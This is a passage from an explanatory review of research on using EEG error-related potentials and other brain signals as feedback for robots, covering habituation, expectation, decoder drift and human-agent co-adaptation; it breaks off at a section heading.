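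The wine-glass experiments at least used people's own decisions as labels, which *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) did not. The researchers used infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain while 25 people watched or steered software agents in simple simulations. Their program estimated how well an agent was doing more accurately than chance, but they defined good performance by comparing the agent's actions with those of ten near-optimal agents. In Flappy Bird, one of the simulations, a viewer who enjoyed seeing the bird crash would therefore have had the same labels as one who hoped it would survive.

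### Predicting choices from passive viewing

Other brain signals have a clearer connection with choice. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) asked in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* whether brain activity could predict what people would choose if they had the chance. Volunteers looked at pictures of snack foods in a brain scanner and only later chose between the snacks. The researchers fitted a statistical model relating the brain activity to the choices, then used it to predict choices between snacks not used to fit the model, and choices by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach can work.

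The volunteers' brain responses to the food predicted their choices, even though nobody had asked them to evaluate it while they looked at it. This is evidence that a response can contain information about preferences without being deliberate, so being involuntary is not by itself a reason to dismiss an ErrP.

But the activity that Smith and colleagues used develops across much of the brain and more slowly than an ErrP. People produced it in response to an option, such as a chocolate bar, when no action had gone wrong or violated an expectation. Most importantly, the researchers used people's choices to work out which patterns of activity meant that they wanted something, whereas ErrP decoders usually learn from the experimenter's list of robot errors.

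*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* describes a stricter test. Participants chose between combinations of two milkshakes in varying amounts, and the researchers used these choices to work out which combinations each person liked equally. Activity in several reward-related areas was higher for combinations the person preferred. It did not differ between combinations the person liked equally, even though these contained different amounts of each milkshake. The areas are therefore unlikely to have been responding only to a physical property of the drinks.

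A similar test for ErrPs would use two paths that look quite different but appeal equally to the observer, perhaps a slow pass near the glass and a fast one farther away. If the observer also found both equally predictable, a response that tracked preference should be the same for both.

Even with milkshakes, the relevant brain areas depended on how people expressed their preferences. The amounts participants bid for the combinations matched their earlier choices, but the bids were associated with activity in different areas. There may be no single brain area where researchers can measure how much a person wants something.

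Activity in reward areas does not always predict choice either. It did in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, where people in a scanner decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was higher for projects they went on to fund, and the difference appeared before they could answer. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* compared people's choices at a speed-dating event with their brain activity while they looked at faces. Their reported impressions predicted whom they chose, but activity in the ventral striatum and another area involved in valuation did not, either alone or together with the reports.

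People's reported impressions still predicted their choices, even though a conversation at the event could have changed their minds about a face they had liked in a photograph. Such changes would have made both the reported impressions and the brain responses less accurate as predictors. In this study, an engineer would have learned more by asking people than by measuring their brain responses.

### Liking without a matching response

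The FRN, the dip that follows feedback, can also fail to reflect stated preferences. In *Like or Dislike?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2014), 17 men and 18 women played a game in which they could entrust points to two strangers, one generous and one selfish, who were both working for the researchers. Participants then watched each stranger gamble. Afterwards they rated how likable the strangers were from −3 to 3, giving the generous one an average of 2.5 and the selfish one −1.1. Men's and women's ratings did not differ reliably.

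Among women, the EEG was more negative when the fair player lost than when the fair player won, and the unfair player's results made no reliable difference. Among men, neither player's results made a reliable difference, so the men's FRN alone would give no reason to think they preferred one player to the other.

This is weak evidence of a difference between men and women. The supporting result was only just significant (p = 0.039), and the researchers measured the dip at different times in men and women because it had peaked earlier in men. People can also like someone without caring whether that person wins a small bet. But the experiment illustrates the risk of treating a weak brain response as indifference, since the men stated a clear preference.

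### Statements that clash with a reader's values

Some experiments record responses to opinions instead of actions. In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009) recorded EEG while strict Christians and non-Christians completed a survey of their attitudes to drugs, medical ethics and other issues. The statements appeared one word at a time. For a reader who opposes euthanasia, "acceptable" is the first sign that the statement "I think euthanasia is an acceptable…" will conflict with their views. The other version of the statement had "unacceptable" instead.

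Readers' brains responded differently to words that clashed with their values than to words that fitted them, starting 200 to 250 milliseconds after the word appeared. The two groups held opposite views on many of the issues, so the same word clashed with one group's values and fitted the other's. The word's length or rarity therefore can't explain the difference. This is an advance on Gherman and Zander's chatbot study, in which they could not distinguish agreement from disagreement.

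The experiment does not settle whether the brain responded to disagreement or to an unexpected word. People who oppose euthanasia probably hear and say that it is unacceptable much more often than the reverse, so "acceptable" may surprise them simply because it is less familiar in that context. Van Berkum and colleagues also found a small increase in the N400, a dip about 400 milliseconds after a word. The dip is usually larger when the word is hard to predict from what came before. They interpret the increase as a sign that strong disagreement affects how the brain processes meaning, but it could equally have occurred because readers had predicted a different word.

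Preference and expectation can differ in someone who has changed their mind. A woman who grew up in a strict church and now supports legal euthanasia may still find "unacceptable" the more familiar ending to a sentence about it. If her brain responds more strongly to "acceptable", the response reflects her old habits of speech, and a chatbot that treated it as disapproval would learn a view she no longer holds.

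In *Online processing of moral transgressions* (Leuthold, Kunkel and colleagues, 2015), participants read short stories in which a word either described something morally unacceptable or contradicted general knowledge. Both kinds of violation produced a larger rise in the EEG at about 200 milliseconds. Contradictions of general knowledge then increased the N400, while moral violations produced a different, longer-lasting rise from about 320 milliseconds.

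This suggests that the earliest response in such experiments is a general reaction to something that does not fit, and that the later rise is more likely to reflect moral evaluation. But Leuthold and colleagues compared acts that most people consider acceptable or unacceptable, so they did not test whether the later rise follows an individual reader's views. A late rise can also occur because something is important or emotionally striking, whether or not the reader objects to it.

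### Responses to unfamiliar faces

In the experiments on moral statements, brain responses broadly agreed with what people said. *Performance on Indirect Measures of Race Evaluation Predicts Amygdala Activation* (Phelps, O'Connor and colleagues, 2000) reported a case in which they did not. A small group of White Americans looked at photographs of unfamiliar Black and White men while a scanner measured activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to threats and other emotionally significant things.

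The researchers compared this activity with three measures of racial attitudes. The first was a questionnaire that asked about these attitudes directly. The second was the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much more slowly people sort faces and words when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when White faces do. The third was how strongly people blinked at a sudden noise while looking at each face, since people blink harder when looking at something they find unpleasant.

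People whose amygdala responded more to Black faces than to White ones tended to show more bias on two indirect measures of racial bias. Their amygdala responses were not related to their answers on a questionnaire. The pattern disappeared in a second experiment, which used the faces of well-known and well-liked Black and White men.

The amygdala response may reflect a dislike that people conceal from others or from themselves. The second experiment makes a general dislike of Black people a less plausible explanation, because the response depended on who the person was. Participants may have been wary of strangers from a group that films and news reports often associate with crime, possibly without believing that the association was fair.

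Later research supports this more limited interpretation. *An fMRI investigation of race-related amygdala activity in African-American and Caucasian-American individuals* (Lieberman, Hariri and colleagues, 2005) found that both Black and White participants had more amygdala activity when they looked at Black faces. Associations that both groups had learned from the same culture might explain this, but a dislike of other racial groups would not. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* (Chekroud, Everett and colleagues, 2014) concluded that learned associations between Black men and threat fit the results better than racial bias in general.

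Brain responses could also give different impressions of the same person depending on whether they are measured immediately or half a second later. In *Separable neural components in the processing of Black and White faces*, Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2004) showed White participants some faces for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice them, and others for about half a second. In the brief presentations, the amygdala responded more to Black faces than to White faces. In the longer ones, this difference was much smaller, and areas of the frontal cortex involved in self-control became more active.

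The connection between the amygdala and the Implicit Association Test is also looser than the original result might suggest. Phelps, Cannistraci and Cunningham (2003) tested a patient with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain and found that her implicit bias was similar to other people's. The amygdala is evidently not necessary for the bias the test measures, even if amygdala activity and bias often occur together.

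Indirect measures that agree with each other may still be poor predictors of what a person will do. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of many studies. It found that the Implicit Association Test predicted brain activity better than it predicted how people treated others, and that overall it did no better than asking people about their attitudes. So a match between a brain response and an implicit test is not a reason to believe the brain response over what the person says.

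Amygdala activity is not an ErrP, and researchers measured it with a scanner instead of electrodes. But a user might react to a home robot in a comparable way, tensing up whenever the unfamiliar machine enters the room while sincerely saying they are glad to have it. The reaction might then stop once they know the robot. A robot trained on recordings from the first week would learn to stay out of the room.

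### What each source of evidence can add

Brain signals can provide some information that people's judgments tend to miss:

- They can indicate when something went wrong. In the wine-glass experiment, the dip began about a tenth of a second before people let go of the joystick. A rating at the end of a pass applies to the whole path and does not identify the moment at which the person became uneasy.
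- They can distinguish degrees of error that people would not bother to report. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, had 16 people steer a cursor that sometimes veered off by between 3 and 60 degrees. The decoder's output rose steadily up to about 30 degrees and then levelled off, while the people themselves answered only "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they had noticed a change. The output also predicted how small a deviation each person could detect, with a correlation of 0.60. These were differences in how large an error seemed, though, and a person can notice a large error without minding it.
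- They can pick up reactions that people do not report, because they are unaware of them, unsure or unwilling to mention them. When people in the cursor experiment answered "maybe", their ErrPs were smaller and later than when they answered "yes", but still visible. A robot could use such a response as a reason to ask a question.

Judgments provide other information that the signals miss:

- People can compare options, including ones that the robot has not tried. Someone who dislikes a close pass may dislike a long detour even more, and can say so.
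- People can give reasons, which help a robot apply what it has learned to new situations. A person who objects to a close pass because the glass is fragile will probably not mind one past a plastic cup. A person who objects because the arm is noisy will mind both.
- People can take account of what happens later. Those who rated completed passes knew whether the glass had survived, and those who reacted halfway through could only guess.
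- People can correct their mistakes. A reader who takes "unacceptable" for "acceptable" may respond as if the statement were offensive, then reread it and agree. The answer on the survey will be right, but the recording will still contain the response to the misread word.

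## What repetition does to the response

Somebody who lives with a robot may see it make the same mistake hundreds of times. If their brain response to the mistake gets weaker, psychologists call the change habituation. That term doesn't explain why the response weakened, and an engineer needs to know why before taking a weaker ErrP as a sign that the person minds the mistake less.

Suppose a kitchen robot bangs the cupboard door whenever it puts away a plate. Its owner's brain responds strongly on the first day and hardly at all a month later. There are three likely reasons:

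- Her senses or her attention may have tired, so that the sound no longer registers as it did.
- She may have learned to expect the bang.
- She may have come to think the bang is acceptable, perhaps because she has found that it does the door no harm.

Her preferences have changed only if she has come to accept the bang. If she is merely tired of it or used to it, she would still pay extra for a robot that closed the door quietly.

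### How expectation alone can make a response fade

A simple learning rule illustrates how far a response could fall without any change in what the person wants. Suppose the robot arm now hits the wine glass on every pass, and the observer at first gives a collision a probability of 0.1. Each collision closes a tenth of the gap between that probability and certainty:

new p = p + 0.1 · (1 − p)

The probability rises to 0.19 after one collision and 0.27 after two. After n collisions it is 1 − 0.9 · 0.9ⁿ, or 0.89 after 20. By then, surprise (−ln p) has fallen about 95%, from 2.30 to 0.12.

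Disappointment also fades if the observer's expected value follows the forecast. In the table, a clean pass is worth 0 and a collision is worth −10.

| Collisions so far | Probability of another | Surprise if it happens | Expected value | Disappointment if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −1.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.76 | −4.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.38 | −6.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.12 | −8.9 | 1.1 |

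The twenty-first collision is as bad as the first, but a system that rewards the robot for weak brain responses would treat the later collisions as an improvement.

But the observer's expected value might not follow the forecast. An owner who is sure that the arm will hit the glass can still compare it with an arm that works properly. If that comparison sets the baseline, disappointment stays at 10 however many glasses break. So the response should last if "expect" means "demand", but fade with repetition if it means "predict".

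After 20 collisions, a clean pass has a probability of only 0.11 and a surprise of 2.2, almost as high as that of the first collision. If the ErrP tracks surprise, the clean pass would evoke a response nearly as large as the first collision did.

The rule gives a different result when errors and correct actions are mixed. Suppose each clean pass closes a tenth of the gap between p and zero. If the arm hits the glass on 20% of passes, the observer's estimate will stay around 0.2, which corresponds to a surprise of about 1.6, however long the session lasts. ErrP experiments usually keep the error rate fixed like this, so a stable response in one of them is not evidence against ErrPs tracking surprise.

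### Different reactions to the same offer

People can react differently to the same event depending on what they have experienced before. In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange* (2013), Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague had 127 people play the ultimatum game in a brain scanner. In each of 60 rounds, a proposer offered to share $20, and the participant could accept the split or reject it and leave both players with nothing. The researchers told participants that they would face a new partner every round, but generated the offers themselves.

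One group of 34 people received 30 low offers, averaging $4, and another group of 31 received 30 high offers, averaging $12. Both groups then received 30 offers averaging $8. (Two other groups received the $8 offers first.) During the $8 rounds, the group used to low offers rejected offers of $6 to $8 less often than the group used to high ones, and reported feeling happier about them.

The group used to low offers also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two areas involved in reward. This result is less secure than the behavioural ones, because the researchers used a threshold that did not correct for the many points in the brain they compared. The difference in the nucleus accumbens remained significant after a correction based on cluster size.

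Xiang and colleagues model each participant's expectation as a running average of the offers, with a starting value of $10 that counts as much as four offers. If every offer equalled its group's average, 30 low offers would bring the expectation down to (4 · 10 + 30 · 4) / 34, or about $4.70, and 30 high ones would raise it to about $11.80. The first $8 offer would then be $3.30 better than expected for the low-offer group and $3.80 worse for the high-offer group. Even after 30 offers of $8, the two groups in the model would expect $6.25 and $10, so the effect of the early rounds would last beyond the end of the experiment.

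The participants' feelings fitted this model well. Each dollar above the expected offer raised their rating by about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose steadily as offers went from worse than expected to better. The anterior insula responded most to offers far from the expectation in either direction, so someone recording only the insula could confuse a generous offer with an insulting one.

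Fatigue can't explain the difference between the groups, since both had received 30 offers before the $8 rounds began. It is harder to tell whether participants had changed what they expected or what they considered fair. Xiang and colleagues call the average expected offer "the norm", a term that could mean either. Somebody who has been offered $4 thirty times might accept $7 because they now consider it fair. They might also find it as unfair as before, but accept it because they are relieved it wasn't $4. The researchers recorded how people felt about each offer, but not what offer they would have considered fair.

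### Getting used to one's own lies

Repetition may also weaken a person's response to their own wrongdoing. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* discusses earlier evidence that self-serving lies grow over time. Researchers have explained this growth as habituation to the bad feeling that comes with lying.

In the experiment behind this explanation, researchers in London showed 55 people 30 photographs of jars of pennies, each photograph twice. Participants advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, how much money each jar contained. In one condition, if the partner overestimated, the participant earned more and the partner earned less. The researchers measured dishonesty by comparing this advice with what the same person said about the same jar when accuracy paid best.

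Participants exaggerated by about £7 on average, and their exaggerations grew over the 60 trials. Lies that helped only the partner did not grow. Tiredness or a drift towards higher guesses is unlikely to explain the growth, because either should have affected both kinds of lie.

The researchers analysed brain scans from 25 of the participants, concentrating on areas associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala. A self-serving lie of a given size was accompanied by less activity in these areas late in the session than early on (p = 0.027), although activity there did not simply decline with time. When activity per pound of dishonesty fell from one trial to the next, the following lie tended to be bigger. This last measure is a little misleading, because it would fall even if the response stayed constant while the lie grew.

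The rules stayed the same from the first jar to the last, and the partner still stood to lose money, but the participants may have changed their minds about how much that mattered. The published results include no ratings of how acceptable people found their lies as the session went on, so they can't show whether the emotional response weakened through repetition alone or because participants came to find lying more acceptable. The amygdala also responds to many things besides guilt.

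Two other papers give further reasons for caution. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* found a slight trend towards less lying over time in its first experiment. Its explanation is that participants were paid for every correct trial, whereas the earlier researchers paid for one trial chosen at random, so participants may have got used to the reward as well as to the lying. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few of the findings would replicate. That estimate is about the whole field and doesn't show that the jar experiment is wrong, but a result with 25 people and a p-value of 0.027 is the kind that often fails to replicate.

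### ErrPs over long sessions and repeated days

ErrPs seem fairly stable under repetition. In *Invariance and variability in interaction error-related potentials and their consequences for classification*, Abu-Alqumsan, Kapeller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ferrez and Millán, who recorded the same people twice, about three months apart. The average ErrPs looked similar both times, and a decoder trained on the first recording was about 80% accurate on the second.

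Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues had people move a ball towards a hole with the keyboard, or select a number using brain signals, while the computer sometimes did the wrong thing. Five participants repeated at least one task on another day, and their average responses looked much the same as before. However, the researchers judged this mainly by eye, and five people is a very small sample. A response that weakens with repetition could also recover overnight, so comparing days may miss fading within a session.

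Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, looked for changes in the response within a single visit. Participants tried to move a cursor by imagining hand movements, and the cursor went the wrong way on 30% of trials whatever they imagined. Thirteen people did the same task at the start and end of the experiment, with two harder versions in between. By the last session, they had seen the cursor go wrong about 108 times. Their ErrPs came earlier than in the first session but were no smaller.

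Yasuhara and Nambu suggest that this was habituation. It might equally reflect practice, since people who have watched a cursor go wrong a hundred times probably recognize the error sooner. A surprise account also predicts the response's unchanged size, because the error rate stayed at 30%. The researchers gave people several minutes' rest between sessions to limit fatigue, which other research has linked to changes in ErrPs.

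Repetition can even make the response stronger. In the cursor experiment by Liu and colleagues, 32 people trained for five days, completing 320 trials a day, half of them with errors. For six-degree errors, the late positive part of the ErrP rose from about 0.9 microvolts on the first day to 1.5 on the fifth. It rose both in the group given feedback on their own answers and in the group given feedback from an ErrP decoder.

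Better detection probably explains some of this increase. In the group with decoder feedback, people noticed 72% of the six-degree errors on the first day and 90% on the last. The other group improved only from 69% to 77%, which could have been chance, but their response grew by about as much. These results don't show that either group came to dislike six-degree errors more. The training taught people to look for small errors, which a robot's owner has good reason to stop doing.

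A general warning about errors does not seem to abolish the response. In *Moderating Role of Presence in EEG Responses to Visuo-haptic Prediction Error*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2025) had people pick up virtual balls. On a quarter of the trials, the system signalled that the hand had grasped the ball before the hand reached it. The researchers had told participants that virtual reality was still in development and that they should carry on if they noticed inaccuracies. The glitches still produced a response about 5.5 microvolts more negative at 300 milliseconds than the response to a normal grasp.

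But participants didn't know which trials would go wrong. Even for someone who has learned that glitches occur in 25% of trials, each one still has a surprise of −ln 0.25, or about 1.4. The comparison is also imperfect because the glitches came midway through a reaching movement and the normal signals came at the end. Gehrke and colleagues combined trials from different parts of the session, so their results can't show whether the response faded.

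None of these experiments followed people who had lived with a faulty robot for weeks. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* noted in 2020 that nobody had systematically investigated how interacting with a robot affects the EEG feedback a person gives it.

### Raising the error rate

Engineers often keep errors rare on purpose. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* fixed the error rate of a spelling program at 20% because earlier work strongly implied that clear ErrPs require infrequent errors. This is sensible for testing a decoder, but it makes the test more like using a new robot that usually works than a familiar one that usually fails.

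ErrPs tend to shrink as errors become more common, but they don't disappear. Ferrez and Millán tested an error rate of 50%, and Chavarriaga and Millán tested 40%. Both found responses similar in shape to those at lower error rates, but smaller. At 50%, errors were as common as correct actions, so surprise at their frequency can't explain the remaining difference between the responses to each. The avatar's errors also still produced a response when they outnumbered its correct actions.

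Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the same point. Their decoders worked better on the two number tasks, where errors typically made up about half the trials, than on the ball task, where they made up 20%. Errors therefore don't have to be rare for decoders to detect them. But the tasks also differed in other ways. In one of the number tasks, people had to move their eyes to see the result only when the computer had made a mistake, which delayed the response and could have made errors easier to identify.

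### A weaker response or a worse decoder

An ErrP system can become less accurate even when the person's brain responds as strongly as before. Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues scored their decoders from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Decoders trained and tested on the same recording averaged between 0.25 and 0.39, depending on the task. Decoders trained on one day and tested on a later one scored 0.13 lower on average. This was a large drop from already low scores, and it occurred in people whose average responses had looked stable.

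Yasuhara and Nambu found a similar mismatch when they changed the difficulty of a second task. In some sessions, participants also balanced a light or heavy ball on a board while they controlled the cursor. The size and timing of the ErrP did not change reliably with the difficulty, but a decoder trained on data recorded without a ball was less accurate when participants balanced the heavy one.

A decoder can become less accurate even when the brain response has not shrunk. It looks for a pattern at particular times and electrodes, so it may miss a response that arrives slightly earlier than it did in training. A change in background activity may also lower its accuracy while the response stays the same. Conversely, a decoder may keep separating errors from correct actions after the response to both has shrunk.

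When a decoder detects fewer ErrPs over time, researchers can test whether the response has faded by training a new decoder on the later recordings. If accuracy recovers, the response was still there and the old decoder was out of date. If it doesn't, they should check the average waveform and the amount of noise before concluding that the response has faded. Either way, the drop alone doesn't show that the person has stopped minding.

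### Telling the causes of fading apart

Once researchers have established that the response itself has faded, they need to find out why. They can start by showing the person a new error. If the owner of the kitchen robot barely responds when it drops a spoon, she may be tired or distracted. If she responds strongly, general fatigue doesn't explain the fading, although her hearing could still have adapted to the sound of the door.

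The new error has to be as easy to recognize as the old one. Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues found that just changing where the computer displayed its result shifted the main peaks of the ErrP by 50 to 70 milliseconds. A difference like that could make a new error seem to restore a response weakened by repetition, or hide a real recovery.

To test for learned expectation, researchers can ask the owner how likely the next bang is, then compare her responses to bangs from the start and end of the month that she considered equally likely. They can also have the robot close the door quietly without warning. The silence should surprise her if she has learned to expect a bang, but not if her hearing has merely adapted.

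Researchers need to ask about acceptance separately. They could ask whether the bang is acceptable in a robot of this kind, or how much she would pay to get rid of it. Either would be better than asking how she feels about the bang, because Xiang and colleagues found that feelings follow expectations. Researchers should ask only occasionally, because asking after every bang would keep drawing her attention to it.

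| Main cause of fading | Response to a new error | Estimated chance of the old error | Acceptability of the old error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fatigue or inattention | Weak | No change needed | Unchanged |
| Learned expectation | Strong | Higher | Unchanged |
| Acceptance | Strong, unless she accepts that error too | No change needed | Higher |

All three probably often happen at once. An owner who hears the bang every day will learn to expect it whether or not she decides that it is harmless. Researchers would therefore have to estimate how much of the decline each measure predicts. Ideally, they would study some owners whose robots bang the door unpredictably and others who have a good reason to change their minds, such as a newly padded hinge.

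### When judgment adapts too

One objection to relying on people's judgments is that they also adapt to familiar wrongs. The participants used to low offers had different brain activity, and they also accepted offers that others rejected, which meant giving up the chance to punish any they thought deserved it. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their moral standards to what they do. It lists gradual rather than abrupt change among the factors that previous research has suggested make this easier. If the kitchen robot banged the door a little harder each week, its owner might never complain.

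This is a good objection to ratings that people give on the spot, because they partly reflect how the latest event compares with recent ones, as the dog trainers' feedback did. But researchers can specify the comparison. They can show the owner her own robot next to a quiet one and ask which she would rather have, or play her a recording from the first week and ask whether she was wrong to complain then.

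A weak ErrP could accompany either a change of mind or resignation, and her reasons would help distinguish the two. If she says that the padding has solved the problem, the robot has less reason to close the door slowly. If she says that she gave up complaining because nothing happened, her original preference probably still stands.

The ErrP probably won't reflect a standard that the owner has stopped applying, either. If it depends on what she has learned to expect, a month of hearing the door bang will have weakened it too. A written note of what she asked for on the first day would be a better record, as would the opinion of a visitor who has never heard the door.

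## What an agent learns when the response is its reward

When a robot learns from a person's ErrPs, its behaviour changes, and the person then gets used to the new behaviour. This mutual adjustment between a person and an agent (any machine or program that learns which actions earn reward) is called co-adaptation. ErrPs may become less frequent because the person has learned what to expect from the robot, so a decline alone doesn't show that the robot has learned what the person wants.

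### Learning a rule the person already has

In the 2017 gesture experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm learned which of three movements to make in response to each of three hand gestures. For each gesture, a program estimated the reward of every movement, added a bonus for movements whose estimates were uncertain, and chose the movement with the highest total. ErrPs were the only reward. Seven people used a simulated arm for 90 actions each, and it made 9.6 mistakes on average. Seven used a real arm for 60 actions each, and it made 4.9. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

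The researchers first trained the robot on another person's gestures with simulated, perfect feedback to avoid a long run of mistakes at the beginning. They list the effect of frequent robot mistakes on the ErrP as an open question. Since ErrPs tend to shrink as errors become more common, the feedback may be weakest at the start, when an untrained robot most needs it.

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander and colleagues (2016) trained a cursor in a similar way. The cursor began by moving around a grid at random while people who knew its target watched. A program detected their brain responses to each move and used them to make some directions more likely and others less, until the cursor headed for the target. The participants did not know they were influencing the cursor. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by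 Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* calls this kind of signal "implicit input".

Zander and colleagues describe their program as building a model of the person's expectations. But if the cursor moves at random, moves towards the target are no more common than other moves, so people's responses probably depended on the goal rather than on how often they had seen each move.

In both experiments, the person had a fixed idea of what the agent should do, and a wrong move stayed wrong however often the agent made it. Correct moves also became more common as the agent improved. An agent that avoided surprising people would therefore have ended up behaving much like one that avoided mistakes.

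Few experiments let a person and an agent adapt to each other. In seven of the 13 laboratory studies in the May 2026 review by Achanccaray and colleagues, researchers staged the robot's mistakes, so the mistakes stayed rare regardless of what the person or the robot learned. In the other six, mistakes arose as the robot learned or interacted with people, and two research groups produced five of those six studies.

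### Robot arms trained on old recordings

In the pick-and-place study, Kim and colleagues (a different group, at Korea University) used ErrPs to train a simulated arm to pick up a red can and put it down at a marker without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. They compared three sets of rewards. The first rewarded only finishing the task and penalized collisions. The second also rewarded staying close to a path the researchers had specified. The third combined the basic task rewards with the brain-based reward, 1 − p. Late in training, the agent with only the basic task rewards succeeded on 0% of attempts, the one with the path reward on 54%, and the one with the brain-based reward on 39%.

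The EEG came from an existing dataset of 12 people who never saw the arm, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that ErrPs can replace much of a hand-written reward. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (Alimardani and Hiraki, 2020) describes the original experiment, in which participants pressed a key for left, right or up, then watched a humanoid robot turn its head, sometimes in a different direction. The Korea University program replayed their EEG recordings while the simulated arm trained.

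The brain responses were recorded years earlier, so they couldn't fade through habituation as the arm repeated its mistakes. The response model also used probabilities and expected values that were fixed before the arm first moved. The study therefore shows that a learning algorithm can make progress with a noisy signal of this kind, but not that the signal would stay useful while a person watched the agent change.

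The results are also weak evidence of what the 12 people wanted. The agents trained with EEG took less direct paths than those trained on the specified path (efficiency of 0.59 against 0.74). Kim and colleagues explain that their method aims to match users' implicit preferences, not to find the shortest path. But no user had reacted to any of these paths, and agents trained on the basic task rewards alone took paths that were about as indirect (0.60).

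Kim and colleagues do not explain how their program chose which recording to play after each movement of the arm. If it played an error recording whenever the arm did something the researchers considered wrong, the useful information came from the researchers and the EEG only added noise. If it chose recordings without regard to the arm's movements, the brain-based reward was unrelated to those movements. A comparison with shuffled recordings would help to show what the EEG contributed. Alimardani and Hiraki describe an earlier experiment by Iturrate and colleagues (2015) that included a similar control. A robot arm learned to reach for targets using the ErrPs of people watching it as its reward, and it learned more than it did from random rewards.

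A second Korea University study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the same dataset to test how much weight the brain signal should have. It added α·(0.5 − p) to the task reward, where p is the estimated probability of an error, so the agent gained reward when an error seemed unlikely and lost it when one seemed likely. The arm succeeded on 22% of attempts without the brain signal and 37% with α at 0.3, but only 14% with α at 0.5, where it also had the fewest collisions. The researchers suggest that too much weight on a noisy signal made the arm overcautious. This is plausible, but collisions varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. In the pick-and-place study, the highest weight tried, 0.7, gave the best results, so there is no general rule yet for setting the weight.

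### Guessing what a robot is looking at

*Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) had a person and a robot adapt to each other. A small humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects, then shifted its gaze between the objects and the person every 0.4 seconds. The person watched for as long as they liked, then pressed a key to guess the object, and the robot revealed its choice.

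At that moment, a decoder classified the person's brain response as a match or a mismatch. A program then made the gaze shifts the robot had just used more likely in future games after a match and less likely after a mismatch. The robot learned only from the decoder, and the researchers used the key presses to check the results.

The 16 volunteers first played 150 games with a robot whose choice was easy to guess, because it looked at its chosen object more often or for longer. They guessed correctly more than 95% of the time. To collect enough mismatches, the researchers had the robot give a false answer in 30% of these games. They used the recordings to train a decoder for each person.

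The volunteers then played four runs of 50 games. At the start of each run, the robot's gaze was random, so they could do no better than chance (33%). In one run, they guessed silently, without pressing a key, which tested whether the method could work without an explicit response.

Achanccaray and colleagues report that correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70 and 90% within 10 to 40 games. The decoder averaged 82% accuracy across 13 of the volunteers. For the other three, it had performed below chance during calibration.

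Success in this game meant that the person could predict the robot, which was the right aim because no gaze pattern was better in itself. A robot that always looked away from its chosen object would have been as good a partner as one that stared at it, as long as the person knew the rule. It also hardly matters whether the response reflected surprise or disappointment, because someone trying to guess correctly feels both when they are confidently wrong. But the game doesn't support Ehrlich and Cheng's further suggestion that ErrPs could guide robots "towards human preferences", because the volunteers had no reason to prefer any gaze pattern except that it helped them guess.

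### How much the person adapted

In 2019, Ehrlich and Cheng, in *A computational model of human decision making and learning*, simulated the person as well as the robot. The simulated person starts each game with the belief that the three objects are equally likely and updates it after every gaze shift using Bayes' rule. When the belief in one object, plus a small allowance for the time spent watching, passes a threshold, the person guesses. The model then computes a prediction error:

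δ = outcome − confidence

The outcome is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who was 90% sure has a δ of 0.1 if they were right and −0.9 if they were wrong. They then strengthen or weaken the association between the gaze shifts they saw and the object they guessed, in proportion to δ.

Ehrlich and Cheng fitted the model to 15 of the volunteers and found that it predicted 70% of their guesses on average. The fitted learning rates were about four times as high after correct guesses as after wrong ones (1.80 and 0.46), which suggests that people learned mostly from their successes.

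The researchers then varied the accuracy of the simulated decoder. With a perfect decoder, the simulated people guessed correctly 78% of the time. They still reached 48% with a useless decoder that was right only half the time. The robot's gaze changed at random in that case, and the simulated people probably learned whatever pattern emerged. Pairs with a perfect decoder therefore beat chance by 45 percentage points, but about 15 of those points required no information from the person's brain. These figures are rough because the simulations left out three volunteers whose guesses the model predicted poorly.

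An engineer could find out whether the robot or the person had adapted by introducing a new person at the end. If the newcomer can read the robot's gaze immediately, the robot has learned a pattern that makes sense to people in general. If the newcomer does no better than chance, the first person has learned a private code.

In the simulations, the decoder's false alarms after correct guesses did much more damage than missed ErrPs after wrong ones. Roughly the opposite was true in the gesture experiment, because its program gave a reward only if two overlapping stretches of EEG both showed no ErrP. A false alarm therefore just withheld a reward, while a missed ErrP rewarded a wrong movement. With the real arm, the robot made more mistakes for people whose ErrPs the decoder often missed. How cautious a decoder should be therefore depends on how the agent learns and, if the person is adapting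 too, on how the person learns.

### An illustration: two ways to hand over a mug

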